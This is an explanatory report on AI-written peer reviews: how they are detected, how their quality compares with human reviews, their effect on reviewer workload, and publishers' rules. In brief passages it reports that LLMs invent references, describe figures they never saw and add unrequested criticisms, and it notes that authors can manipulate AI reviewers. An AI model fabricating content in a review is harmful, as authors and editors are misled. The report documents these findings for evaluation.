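A reviewer who asks an LLM to polish a review may not realise that it has also changed the content. When Saha and colleagues attached the manuscript, left out the instruction to preserve the content or set a generous word limit, the LLMs sometimes added new criticisms. A reviewer who submits these without checking them has unintentionally delegated part of the judgement to the LLM. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews from these looser requests as AI.

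### Fresh comparisons, invented references and misplaced comments

Several authors who suspected a reviewer, including Lo Vecchio and Hong, had a chatbot review their paper and found that its review resembled the one they had received. Saha and colleagues tested a more thorough version of this comparison. They generated 45 AI reviews of each paper, using three models and several sets of instructions, and trained software to classify reviews by their similarity to these. The software caught more than 97% of the fully AI-generated reviews, but it also mislabelled 2% to 4% of the purely human reviews and 4% to 8.2% of those polished with AI, depending on how similarity was measured.

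Comparing a review by eye with one or two chatbot reviews is likely to be even less reliable, because any competent reviewer may raise a paper's obvious problems and a chatbot will probably raise them too. Editors also have to keep the manuscript confidential, so they can't paste it into a public chatbot to generate reviews for comparison.

Invented references are easier to check. An LLM can produce a convincing title, authors and year for a paper that doesn't exist, and ICLR's organisers say such references often result from extensive or careless LLM use. People also misremember years and misspell names, so an editor should first look for a real paper that the reviewer might have meant. If there is none, AI is the most likely explanation, though the reviewer may have used it only to find literature.

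Comments on things that aren't in the paper are the weakest evidence of AI, because careless reviewers made them long before chatbots existed. They are much better evidence that the reviewer didn't read the manuscript properly. The editorial system at the journal Research and Science Today checks whether each report refers to specific data, methods and claims in the manuscript, and alerts the editors to any report that doesn't, whether or not anyone suspects AI.

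## Are AI-written reviews worse than human ones?

The best AI reviews now seem at least as useful to authors as most human ones. Recent models catch many technical errors, and editors who didn't know whether a review was written by an AI or a person have tended to prefer the AI's. The models are weaker at judging whether a result is new or important, and different models can reach very different verdicts on the same paper. Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that researchers set up and described. But in a case like November's, the editor doesn't know which model a reviewer used, what they asked it to do or whether they read the answer.

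### The Harvard comparison

The strongest result in favour of AI comes from King and Worthington, who used papers submitted to rapidPeer. This Harvard service, developed by an institute that King directs, pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Their sample had 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about their review, 88% rated its quality as high or very high.

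Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In one, it received the anonymised manuscript and the same instructions as rapidPeer's human reviewers. In the other, it had instructions written for an AI system and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the human and AI reviews of each paper overall and in up to seven areas, including theory, methods and sources. Dolan explains that the researchers ran each comparison twice, switching the order of the reviews, and counted a win only if GPT-5.5 chose the same review both times. According to Turner, it chose the AI review in every pair. In a later check, GPT-5.5 was also given the manuscript and still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

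Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten random pairs of reviews, without knowing that AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 cases, or 87%. All 30 judgements came from the same three people, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 70% to 95%, but even 70% is a clear majority.

The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. But if an AI review made three times as many claims as a human one, authors would still have about the same number of wrong claims to deal with.

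Li objects to using an AI judge because AI models tend to produce similar judgments. Li also doubts that the editors could assess a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or a dedicated reviewer would. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports further objections from researchers who had examined the working paper's appendix. They found that almost all the papers were quantitative and that an LLM had generated the criteria for comparing the reviews. They also suspected that the editors were not specialists in the papers' subjects.

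King and Worthington don't appear to have replied publicly to either critic, but the working paper already addresses some of these points. The AI reviews still ranked higher when the researchers rewrote the human ones in an AI style, so a preference for familiar prose doesn't fully explain the result. The objection about criteria applies mainly to the rankings for separate areas, since GPT-5.5 made the overall ranking from the two reviews alone.

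Li's point about the editors is harder to answer. Someone who hasn't studied a paper can tell whether a criticism is clear and well argued, but not whether it is the most important one. Yang and colleagues had already shown that new instructions can make an AI review look far better reasoned while hardly changing what it criticises. The narrow range of papers is also a limitation. King and Worthington did include some purely qualitative studies, but if there were only a few, the result is weak evidence about history or anthropology.

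Erz nevertheless credits King and Worthington with careful checks and an honest discussion of limitations, considers LLMs excellent at reviewing and uses them on drafts. Erz mainly objects to the implication that people could therefore stop reviewing. King and Worthington do not draw that conclusion. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to help authors revise, not to decide whether a paper suits a particular journal, and King and Worthington did not measure whether either kind of review led to better papers.

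### An AI review for every paper at a conference

The AAAI-26 trial tested AI reviews on papers that had not yet been accepted or rejected. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built for it. An LLM examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (how it frames the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. The system then drafted a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. People inspected the potential problems that a final automatic check found. The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day and gave no scores or recommendations.

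Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews had better average ratings on six of nine criteria. They led by 0.67 points on identifying technical errors, 0.61 on raising points the respondent hadn't considered and 0.48 on thoroughness. The human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors themselves (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

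The survey also invited comments, and 320 respondents left usable ones. The most common complaints were the three weaknesses Li had noted (poor big-picture judgement, nitpicking and verbosity), followed by factual misreadings and a shallow grasp of the research field. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

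These ratings probably make the AI reviews look somewhat better than they were. Taking part was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also had less reason to resent an AI review, which carried no score, than a human review that might have led to their paper's rejection. Resentment can't explain everything, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, who had to use the reviews to reach a decision.

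### Smaller comparisons

Editors at a cardiology journal also preferred the AI reviews. For *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 77 human reviews and 40 manuscripts from the journal's files. The journal had accepted half of the manuscripts. The researchers used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to produce 41 more reviews. Two investigators put all 118 reviews into the same format and removed phrases typical of LLMs, and two editors scored them without knowing which were AI-written. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 points and the human ones 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues count the AI reviews as better on five of seven criteria, but their figures also show a small, statistically significant lead on a sixth, comprehension of the manuscript.

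AI had no such lead on recommendations. The AI reviews agreed with the journal's final decision on 27 of the 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The majority view of the human reviewers agreed with it on 23 of 32 (71.9%), excluding manuscripts on which they were evenly split. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The human reviewers also had an advantage, because the editors presumably had their reports when deciding.

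King and Worthington summarise a comparison of human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. The human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did.

Authors also favoured human reviews in a survey reported in *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026). The respondents' papers had been through Review Commons, a service that arranges peer review of preprints independently of any journal, and then received an additional review from an AI platform called qed. The 109 authors who rated both kinds of review gave the human ones higher marks for insight and scientific understanding, and rated the two kinds about equally on clarity and politeness.

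The authors in that survey compared one AI review with the combined reports of typically three people, a much harder test than the one at AAAI-26. They also knew which review was which. Mastboim and Rechavi founded qed and Lemberger manages Review Commons, so the researchers had an interest in both sides of the comparison, though the result is not the one qed's founders would have hoped for.

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists assess the criticisms in AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. However, its individual criticisms were less often correct. King and Worthington found the reverse with Claude Opus 4.8, so it isn't safe to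 assume that AI reviews in general contain more or fewer mistakes than human ones.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity, already familiar from AI-text detectors, falls when a reviewer misses real flaws. Specificity falls when a reviewer objects to sound papers.

Sensitivity = flawed papers in which the reviewer finds the flaw / all flawed papers

Specificity = sound papers the reviewer lets through / all sound papers

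An editor needs to know both how often a reviewer accepts bad papers and how often they reject good ones. A reviewer could avoid the first error by rejecting every paper, or the second by accepting every paper, without helping the editor tell good papers from bad.

Hamroun tested four models on 200 published articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews. If every article is counted as sound, their overall specificity, the share of sound articles they did not mark for major revision or rejection, was only 24%. Specificity for individual models ranged from zero to 82.5%. The model at zero recommended major revision or rejection for every article, so its recommendations would not help an editor distinguish sound articles from flawed ones.

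To measure sensitivity, Hamroun planted one serious flaw in the methods or statistics of each manuscript. The best model found 121 of the 200 flaws (60.5%), and the worst found 34 (17.0%). Models often called for major revision without finding the planted flaw, so an editor could not treat that recommendation as a sign that they had found it.

The specificity figure depends on the assumption that a published article needs no major revision, which is doubtful. Good journals sometimes publish papers with serious errors, and some of the models' objections may have been right. The models may also have treated the articles as first submissions, for which requests for major revision are normal. In the cardiology study, only nine of the 77 first-round human reports recommended acceptance or minor revision. A fairer test would be to send Hamroun's 200 articles to human reviewers who didn't recognise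 them and count how many they passed.

An editor's rejection is also an unreliable sign that a paper is flawed. All 40 manuscripts in the cardiology study have since been published, including the 20 that the journal rejected. The journal may have rejected those 20 more because of its priorities than because of errors in the papers.

Doubts about the standard can't explain why the models disagreed so much about the same articles. Whatever share of the articles really needed major changes, at least one model was far off. The planted flaws are stronger evidence than the verdicts, because Hamroun knew those flaws were there.

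Other models have been far too lenient. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and Gemini on 300 manuscripts submitted to three ophthalmology journals in 2023 and 2024. Human reviewers rejected 73% of them, and each model rejected 2%. An editor who knows only that a verdict came from AI therefore can't tell whether it is likely to be too harsh or too lenient.

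### Finding planted errors

Human reviewers are not very good at finding errors either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites two older experiments in which medical reviewers read manuscripts containing deliberate errors. In one, they found about a third of the ten major errors, and in the other, an average of 2.6 out of nine. A sensitivity of 60%, like that of Hamroun's best model, compares well with these results, though the papers and errors were different.

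Biswas and colleagues tested whether their elaborate system caught more errors than a single prompt asking for a review. They had an LLM insert 783 errors, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review had caught the inserted error.

| Where the error was | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
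| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

Both versions did best on correctness and worst on significance. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the significance errors, but the system left some of these out when it compiled the final review, so part of the weakness was in choosing what to report.

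*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading models and two commercial reviewing tools on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, since different systems missed different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A missing detail leaves no wrong number or contradictory sentence for a model to detect. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so nobody knows how many groundless objections an editor would have to read to find the 93 real errors.

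The choice of system also mattered in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested systems on 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Two freely available models trained specifically to write reviews caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. On the astrophysics papers, a reviewing tool from Stanford caught 40.7%, and a system called SKEPTHICAL caught about 71%. In one set of results, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of all errors, but its rate was 22% for one type and 80% for another. Most systems found blatant errors more easily than subtle ones.

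*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that LLM reviewers described figures they had not received. When they did receive the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and found fewer errors.

Li mentions another such experiment, in which Brian and colleagues planted errors in clinical trials to see who could find more. Li agrees that AI is good at spotting errors, but thinks this task is little like ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where a reviewer may be reading a paper with no outright mistakes and wondering whether the experiment answers the question at all.

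Errors that researchers plant may also be easier to find than accidental ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a 2025 test called SPOT, which used 91 real errors that authors had confirmed in 83 published papers. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at least 93.9% of the errors each model reported were not on the list. Some of those reports may have been correct, since the list can't include every error in the papers. The models are old by now, so the test is better evidence that real errors are hard to find than that current models can't find them.

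### Why the results differ

The comparisons had different judges, and they also set AI against very different human reviews.

| Comparison | AI reviewer | Human reviews | Judges | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Long reports by paid experts | GPT-5.5 and three former editors, not told the source | AI |
| Biswas and colleagues | Multi-stage system | Ordinary conference reviews | Authors and committee members, told the source | AI on six of nine criteria |
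| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Ordinary journal reviews | Two editors, not told the source | AI on five of seven criteria |
| Lemberger and colleagues | qed, version 1.0 | Usually three reports combined | Authors, told the source | Human, except on clarity and politeness |

Editors usually judge a review from its text, and an orderly, complete and courteous one makes a good impression. Authors know their paper and can tell when a criticism rests on a misunderstanding, but they have a stake in the outcome and might prefer whichever reviewer liked the paper or asked for less work. The type of judge can't be the whole explanation, however, because authors favoured AI reviews at AAAI-26 but human ones in Lemberger and colleagues' survey. The number of human reports that the AI review was compared with may account for much of that difference.

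The model and its instructions matter at least as much. In Biswas and colleagues' test, a better procedure raised the share of errors caught from 43% to 64%. The four models Hamroun tested on a single set of papers differed even more. Results also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT-4o's leniency towards ophthalmology papers is weak evidence about the models reviewers use now. The model in King and Worthington's study was no longer the newest by October 2026, when Turner wanted an AI review of their paper, because Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was already available.

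The answer also depends on whether a study tests how well reviewers find errors or how well they judge importance. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review* tests the two separately on papers presented at two major finance meetings in 2024. GPT-4o rated each paper for correctness, exposition, originality and significance, and the study then checked which papers the three leading finance journals published within two years. A rise of one standard deviation in the model's overall score was associated with a 44% higher chance of publication, after controlling for the authors' reputations. But only the ratings for correctness and exposition had any predictive power, and giving the model a guide with instructions to weigh importance did not help.

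Publication in a top journal is an imperfect measure of importance, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, the result fits the complaints at AAAI-26 and the low detection rate for errors of significance. The main evidence against it comes from King and Worthington, whose AI reviews also won on theory and ideas. However, their judges rated the reviews' comments on a paper's ideas and could not check them against specialists' later assessments of the paper, so an eloquent but mistaken view of its importance could have won.

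This weakness is more serious for an editor than for an author. An author can use a list of technical corrections and ignore the reviewer's opinion of the topic. An editor with room for one paper in ten has to choose among many technically sound ones, and needs to know which of them specialists would want to read.

### A careful system and a pasted answer

Most of these results describe AI reviewing under good conditions. At AAAI-26, the system had tools for checking calculations and literature, people inspected doubtful output, and labels identified the reviews as AI-written. King and Worthington used one of the best models available, at its highest reasoning setting, with fixed instructions. A reviewer who secretly pastes a manuscript into a chatbot may use a weaker model, attach only part of the paper, or ask for reasons to reject it. Zhu and colleagues showed that even a 2023 model could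 argue convincingly for rejection on request.

The 43% that a single prompt caught in Biswas and colleagues' test is probably the nearest available estimate for a pasted review, though a rough one. Newer models appear to do better with simple instructions, since GPT-5.5 reached 60.5% on other papers. A pasted review could therefore be excellent, but the editor cannot tell from the text whether it is. If the journal chooses the system itself, the editor can measure how often it misses planted flaws or objects to good papers. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, as *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) discusses.

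Even Li supports giving reviewers AI feedback on reports they have written themselves. The reviewer still has to read the paper and form an opinion. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar and colleagues tested such feedback in a randomised study of about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 and found that it helped.

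## Do AI-written reviews relieve the strain on peer review or add to it?

A reviewer who has a chatbot write a report saves several hours, but some or all of that work then falls to the editor, who has to check the report, and to the authors, who have to answer it. Fast, competent AI reports could still help journals that can't find enough reviewers, especially if the journals ran the AI themselves. Journals record dates and decisions but rarely hours of work, so most of the evidence on either side is indirect.

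### More papers, fewer willing reviewers

In *Is Growth Always Good News?*, Dahl (2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, the submission system Dahl manages, received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth had been 17% the year before. Submissions rose 81% at journals with fewer than 15 papers a quarter and 20% at those with more than 1,500.

Individual journals and conferences have similar figures. Gartenberg and colleagues counted 42% more submissions to *Organization Science* from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. *Academic Publishing in the Age of Generative AI* (Hanneke, Hering and colleagues, 2026), the editorial that Blake cited, reports that *Business and Information Systems Engineering* (BISE) received 96 papers in 2010, 302 in 2020 and 602 in 2025. AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference,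 about twice as many as the year before, and Verma notes that it tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. ICLR 2026 had 18,054 reviewers for 19,525 papers, according to the *Research and Science Today* editorial *"Give only a Positive Review". What does Peer Review still certify?* (2026).

Researchers increasingly decline or don't answer journals' invitations to review. On ScholarOne, they accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). American Nurse, a nursing journal, reports the same decline as a rise from 2.3 to 4.5 invitations per reviewer. Those figures are the inverse of the acceptance rates (1/0.43 is about 2.3 and 1/0.22 is about 4.5), so "reviewer" here means anyone who agreed to review, whether or not they submitted a review.

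Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, says it takes 4.5 invitations to secure a single review. That is probably a little low, because some reviewers accept an invitation but never deliver. At the journal *Cyberpsychology*, 14% of those who accepted in 2025 did this, according to its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025*. At that rate, an editor would need about 5.2 invitations (4.5/0.86) for each completed review. Some editors need many more. Open Forum's *How peer review lost the plot* describes a survey of 139 editors of Australian journals, some of whom had to send 30 or more invitations to find two reviewers.

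Refusals also cause delays. For every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never reply. If 22 of the 100 accept, that is more than 18 days of waiting per reviewer found, though the delay is shorter when an editor invites several people at once.

RoRI's *The Future of Peer Review* (2026), which draws on 39 interviews, describes peer review as "at a breaking point". Silverchair is more cautious and attributes part of the problem to how editors find reviewers, since the methods they use most are also the least successful. ScholarOne's pool of reviewers has grown by 54% since 2018. But invitations to review have more than doubled while the share accepted has halved, so the number of accepted invitations may have barely changed.

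BISE's records also show that comparing only two years can mislead. The average time before a reviewer agreed rose from 31 days in 2019 to 43 in 2025, but it had been 42 days in 2018 and 48 in 2015. The decline in the share of invitations that reviewers accepted is clearer, since the 2025 rate of 57.5% was the lowest since at least 2010. BISE also had more papers to review, with about 66 passing the editors' first screening in 2020 and up to 124 in 2025, while the number of reviewers fell from 288 to 270.

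### How much of the growth comes from AI

Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the growth in submissions to *Organization Science* to AI. They ran Pangram's detector on the abstracts of papers submitted since 2021. After ChatGPT's release, the number of papers with little or no AI text in the abstract fell, and the number with more AI text rose enough to offset that fall and account for the overall increase.

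This shows which authors used AI to write, but not which papers exist because of it. Suppose a journal's submissions rise from 100 papers, all human-written, to 142, of which 82 contain AI text. The same authors might have written 40 of those 82 without AI, and a growing field might have produced some of the other 42 anyway. Gartenberg and colleagues also label January 2022 to November 2023 as the period before ChatGPT, although ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If AI was already adding submissions in 2023, the 42% figure understates the increase.

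Their comparison of business schools is stronger evidence. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in a list of leading journals, and some schools responded by publishing more in them. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar earlier records but had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, yearly submissions per school rose by about 1.2 more papers at the responsive schools than at the others. Papers with more than minimal AI text accounted for the whole difference. This suggests that AI adds papers where universities reward authors for publishing a lot. However, excluding schools in mainland China and Hong Kong reduced the difference by a third, and Gartenberg and colleagues caution that their measure of incentives is noisy.

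AI can explain only part of the growth in submissions at BISE. They rose by about 11% a year from 2010 to 2022 and by about 22% a year from 2022 to 2025. At the earlier rate, the journal would have received about 450 papers in 2025 instead of 602. Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, it would account for only a little over half of the growth since 2022. Hanneke and colleagues also point to a larger research community and the journal's growing popularity. Dahl says that ScholarOne's data can't separate these explanations, although a surge at the smallest journals is what low-effort AI papers would produce.

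Most heavily AI-written papers never reach a reviewer. At *Organization Science*, editors desk-rejected 69.6% of papers whose abstracts scored above 70% for AI text, compared with 43.7% of those scoring below 15%. But Munger guesses that handling a paper through review takes editors 20 times as long as a desk rejection, not counting the reviewers' time. If that guess is right, the 30% of heavily AI-written papers that editors send out would take up about nine-tenths of the time they spend on such papers. These papers may also drive reviewers away. Munger is now much less likely to review for journals that send out AI-written papers instead of rejecting them.

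### Why delays grow so steeply

When a journal is nearly full, a small increase in submissions can cause a large increase in delay. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, show this with a standard formula for the average time a paper spends in a queue:

*T* = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of papers that arrive each month and μ is the number the journal can handle. If it can handle 100 and receives 80, *T* is 1/20 of a month. If it receives 95, *T* is 1/5 of a month, so a 19% increase in submissions quadruples the average time. At 99 papers, *T* is a whole month.

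Delays grow this way because papers arrive unevenly and a journal can clear a backlog only with spare capacity. Suppose a journal can handle 100 papers a month, and a busy spell leaves 20 extra papers waiting. If it normally receives 80 papers a month, it catches up in one month. If it receives 95, it needs four months, during which another busy spell may begin.

This simplified model assumes random arrivals, a single round of review, a fixed capacity, and a journal that finishes one paper before starting the next. Taken literally, it gives an average time of a day and a half when 80 papers arrive. Real reviewers work on many papers in parallel and take weeks over each, so total waiting times would rise by less than a factor of four.

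Journals can also add editors. *Organization Science* increased its deputy editors from 6 to 11 and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. This kept the average workload of deputy editors and reviewers from rising, although some deputy editors handled more than 250 manuscripts a year.

In the model, capacity is the total hours reviewers can give divided by the hours each paper needs. If reviewers give a journal 1,000 hours a month and each paper needs two five-hour reviews, the journal can handle 100 papers a month. Five hours is a reasonable figure, since in *SciPoll Insights*, a poll of reviewers by the company SciPinion, 41% said they usually spent two to four hours on a review and 31% said four to eight.

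Suppose 95 papers arrive each month and some reviews are so poor that the editor needs a third reviewer. If this happens with one paper in 20, capacity falls to about 97.6 papers and the average time nearly doubles. If it happens with one in ten, capacity falls to 95.2 and the average time becomes 21 times as long. When submissions are close to capacity, a few useless reports can greatly increase the average time, but a small saving in reviewers' time could reduce it just as much.

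### Who does the work instead

The table compares three ways of getting one report on a paper, using invented hours. The authors spend an hour on each point. A human report has ten points and an AI-written one has 23, as in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

| Hours spent by | Reviewer writes the report | AI writes it and the editor forwards it | AI writes it and the editor replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
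| First reviewer | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Editor | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Replacement reviewer | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Authors | 10 | 23 | 10 |
| Total | 15.5 | 25.5 | 19 |

If the editor forwards the AI-written report, the reviewer saves 4.5 hours, but the editor spends 1.5 more hours and the authors spend 13 more. If the editor discards it, the authors don't have to deal with the long list, but the editor has to find another reviewer, which cancels the apparent saving in reviewer time and delays the paper by weeks.

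The result depends mainly on the length of the list. With 13 extra points, the forwarded report takes more time overall if the authors spend more than about 14 minutes on each. With only ten points in total, it would save three hours. Some of the extra points may also improve the paper, which would make them worth the authors' time.

Actual AI-written reviews may be closer to the short version. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews, holding the paper and the reviewer constant. Fully AI-generated reviews were about 27 words longer than human ones, in a sample where reviews averaged about 1,100 words, and chance could explain the difference. But they were much harder to read, by 2.4 standard deviations on a formula that penalises long words and sentences. The researchers infer that editors and authors need more time to understand them. That is plausible, but the study did not time anyone,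 and specialists may have less trouble with long words than the formula implies.

Suspicious reports also create work for journal staff. Knowledgespeak, a publishing trade site, describes staff wondering why two reports sound familiar when they aren't similar enough to justify an investigation. It calls this "expensive" because there is no finding yet.

The time a reviewer saves by using AI helps the journal only if the reviewer returns the report sooner or accepts more invitations. On SciRev, a site where authors rate journals, an anonymous author describes waiting 34 weeks in 2025 for a single report that seemed AI-generated, and a detector supported that suspicion. The author found its points "quite sensible", and the journal accepted the paper. One anonymous case can't show what usually happens, but this wait was evidently far longer than a chatbot needed to write the report.

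### How AI reports could shorten the queue

Times Higher Education's *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed* sets out the case for replacing human referees. Journals reject many papers on first submission, and each journal they try next may ask for new reviews, which could multiply the annual reviewing burden by five or more. AI referees would lighten that burden and deliver their reports almost immediately, and editors wouldn't have to send five invitations to get each report.

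A fast AI review is useful only if it helps the editor decide which papers to accept. Verma and colleagues had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two accepted about two-thirds. An editor with such reports would still have to do most of the selection.

Bhargava and colleagues propose keeping human reviewers but giving them an AI review that the journal has commissioned, together with the authors' response to it. In their model, the error in the reviewers' combined estimate of a paper's quality has this variance:

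*V* = *w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*B*

*A* is the variance of the AI review's error, *B* is the variance of the average of the reviewers' own errors, and *w* is the weight the reviewers give to the AI review. A larger *V* means a less accurate estimate.

In one of their examples, two reviewers with AI help spend 10% less time in total than three without it. *A* is 1.54, which makes the AI review less accurate than a single human one, and *B* is 0.57. The three unassisted reviewers produce a *V* of 0.476. If the two assisted reviewers give the AI review a weight of one-fifth, their *V* is 0.427, so the journal gets a slightly better estimate from less work. For the journal with room for 100 papers a month, a 10% cut in reviewing time would raise capacity to 111. If 95 papers arrived each month, the average time would fall by more than two-thirds.

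The benefit disappears if reviewers rely on the AI too much. With the same numbers but a weight of one-half, *V* rises to 0.53, which is worse than three unassisted reviewers. If both reviewers forward the same AI report, giving it a weight of one, *V* is 1.54, more than three times the figure for the unassisted panel. The benefit therefore depends on reviewers still forming their own opinions, a step they skip when they submit a review the AI wrote for them.

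The figures in this example are assumptions. One is that AI help makes each hour of a reviewer's time about 28% more productive, although Bhargava and colleagues accept that an AI review could instead distract or mislead reviewers. The model also leaves out the editor's time and the time authors need to respond to the AI review, so it can't show whether total work would fall.

The AAAI-26 trial showed that AI can supply enough reports. But its organisers added them to at least two human reviews of each paper, so the trial did not reduce the number of reviewers they needed.

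### Evidence from ordinary journals

Gartenberg and colleagues also looked at whether AI reviews changed editors' decisions at *Organization Science*. Papers whose reviews were entirely AI-generated were about three percentage points more likely to be unsuccessful than papers with entirely human reviews, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The researchers think editors very likely ignored the AI reviews and relied on their own judgement or the other reviewers. If so, the editors did work that the reviewers had agreed to do. But the result would look the same if the AI reviews had led editors to the decisions that human reviews would have, and the margin of error is wide enough that the study could have missed a substantial effect.

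Li noted that no study had examined AI reviews in ordinary journal cycles, and this evidence doesn't fill that gap. *Organization Science* is an ordinary journal, but Gartenberg and colleagues analysed existing texts and decisions rather than assigning AI reviews to some papers and human reviews to others. AAAI-26 was a conference, and Bhargava and colleagues built a model. None of these researchers measured how long authors spend answering an AI-written review, the burden that concerns Li most.

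## What do journals' rules allow, and do they work?

Most large publishers forbid reviewers to put a manuscript into a public chatbot, and many let them use AI to improve their report's wording if they tell the editor. Elsevier, Springer Nature, PLOS and the JAMA Network all forbid reviewers to leave the review itself to AI. The limited evidence suggests that bans reduce AI use somewhat but are far from ending it.

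### The main publishers' rules

Elsevier has relaxed its rules. An earlier version, quoted in *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, barred reviewers from uploading even their own report to an AI tool, since it might contain confidential information about the manuscript. The current version, *Generative AI policies for journals* (June 2026), lets reviewers use AI to improve a report's language and structure or to search for background literature. They may use only "private" tools, which do not keep, share or learn from what users enter, and they still may not enter any part of the manuscript.

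Springer Nature instead sorts uses of AI by risk. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a framework from August, has three levels. Green covers uses that don't affect the reviewer's judgement, such as translating comments. Amber covers uses that contribute to the critique, such as recommending a statistical test, and requires human checking and disclosure. Red covers forbidden uses, including "delegating peer review to an LLM". A reviewer may therefore get more help with the substance of a review at Springer Nature than at Elsevier. But the line between amber and red depends on whether the reviewer or the AI did the thinking, and Saha and colleagues found that detectors can't show this.

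The non-profit publisher PLOS bans reviewers from using AI to summarise or evaluate a submission. Its *Ethical Publishing Practice* also requires them to explain how they checked any AI output, and authors see this disclosure with the decision. IOP Publishing's *Ethical policies for reviewers* allows AI to correct, clarify or translate a finished report but not to write any part of it. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, still prohibits entering a manuscript into an outside AI tool, according to RheumNow's summary of the August 2026 rules. Journal Metrics says the ban also covers the draft review.

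| Publisher | Manuscript text in an AI tool | AI help with the report's wording | Disclosure by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Banned | Allowed in private tools | Required, except for basic spelling and grammar checks |
| Springer Nature | Banned in public or unsecured tools; limited use may be acceptable in secure ones | Allowed | Expected |
| PLOS | Banned | Allowed if the text reveals nothing confidential | Required, except for language corrections |
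| JAMA Network | Banned in outside tools | Banned if it means entering the review into an outside tool | The journals ask every reviewer |
| IOP Publishing | Banned | Allowed | Expected |

Elsevier lets reviewers polish their reports with AI, but its answers to reviewers' questions also forbid entering "any information" from the manuscript. A useful report is full of such information. For example, "A third of the control group dropped out before week six" reveals an unpublished result, so a reviewer who follows the rule strictly can't have AI polish that sentence. They can use AI only on generic comments that would fit any paper. PLOS's rule has the same effect. Elsevier's old ban on uploading reports was stricter but easier to follow.

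Some journals go further. Hoch (2025), who heads publication ethics at PLOS, notes in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* that *Science* forbids generative AI in peer review altogether.

### Guidance from outside the publishers

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on misconduct, and many publishers, including PLOS, follow its guidance. According to RST Journal's *The Rise of AI-Generated Peer Reviews*, COPE considers peer review a human responsibility that reviewers should not delegate to a generative AI tool. Journal Metrics reports that COPE is revising its statements on the integrity of peer review. An author who suspects an AI-written review can complain to COPE, but only about how the journal handled the matter. COPE doesn't intervene in editorial decisions, according to PLOS's policy.

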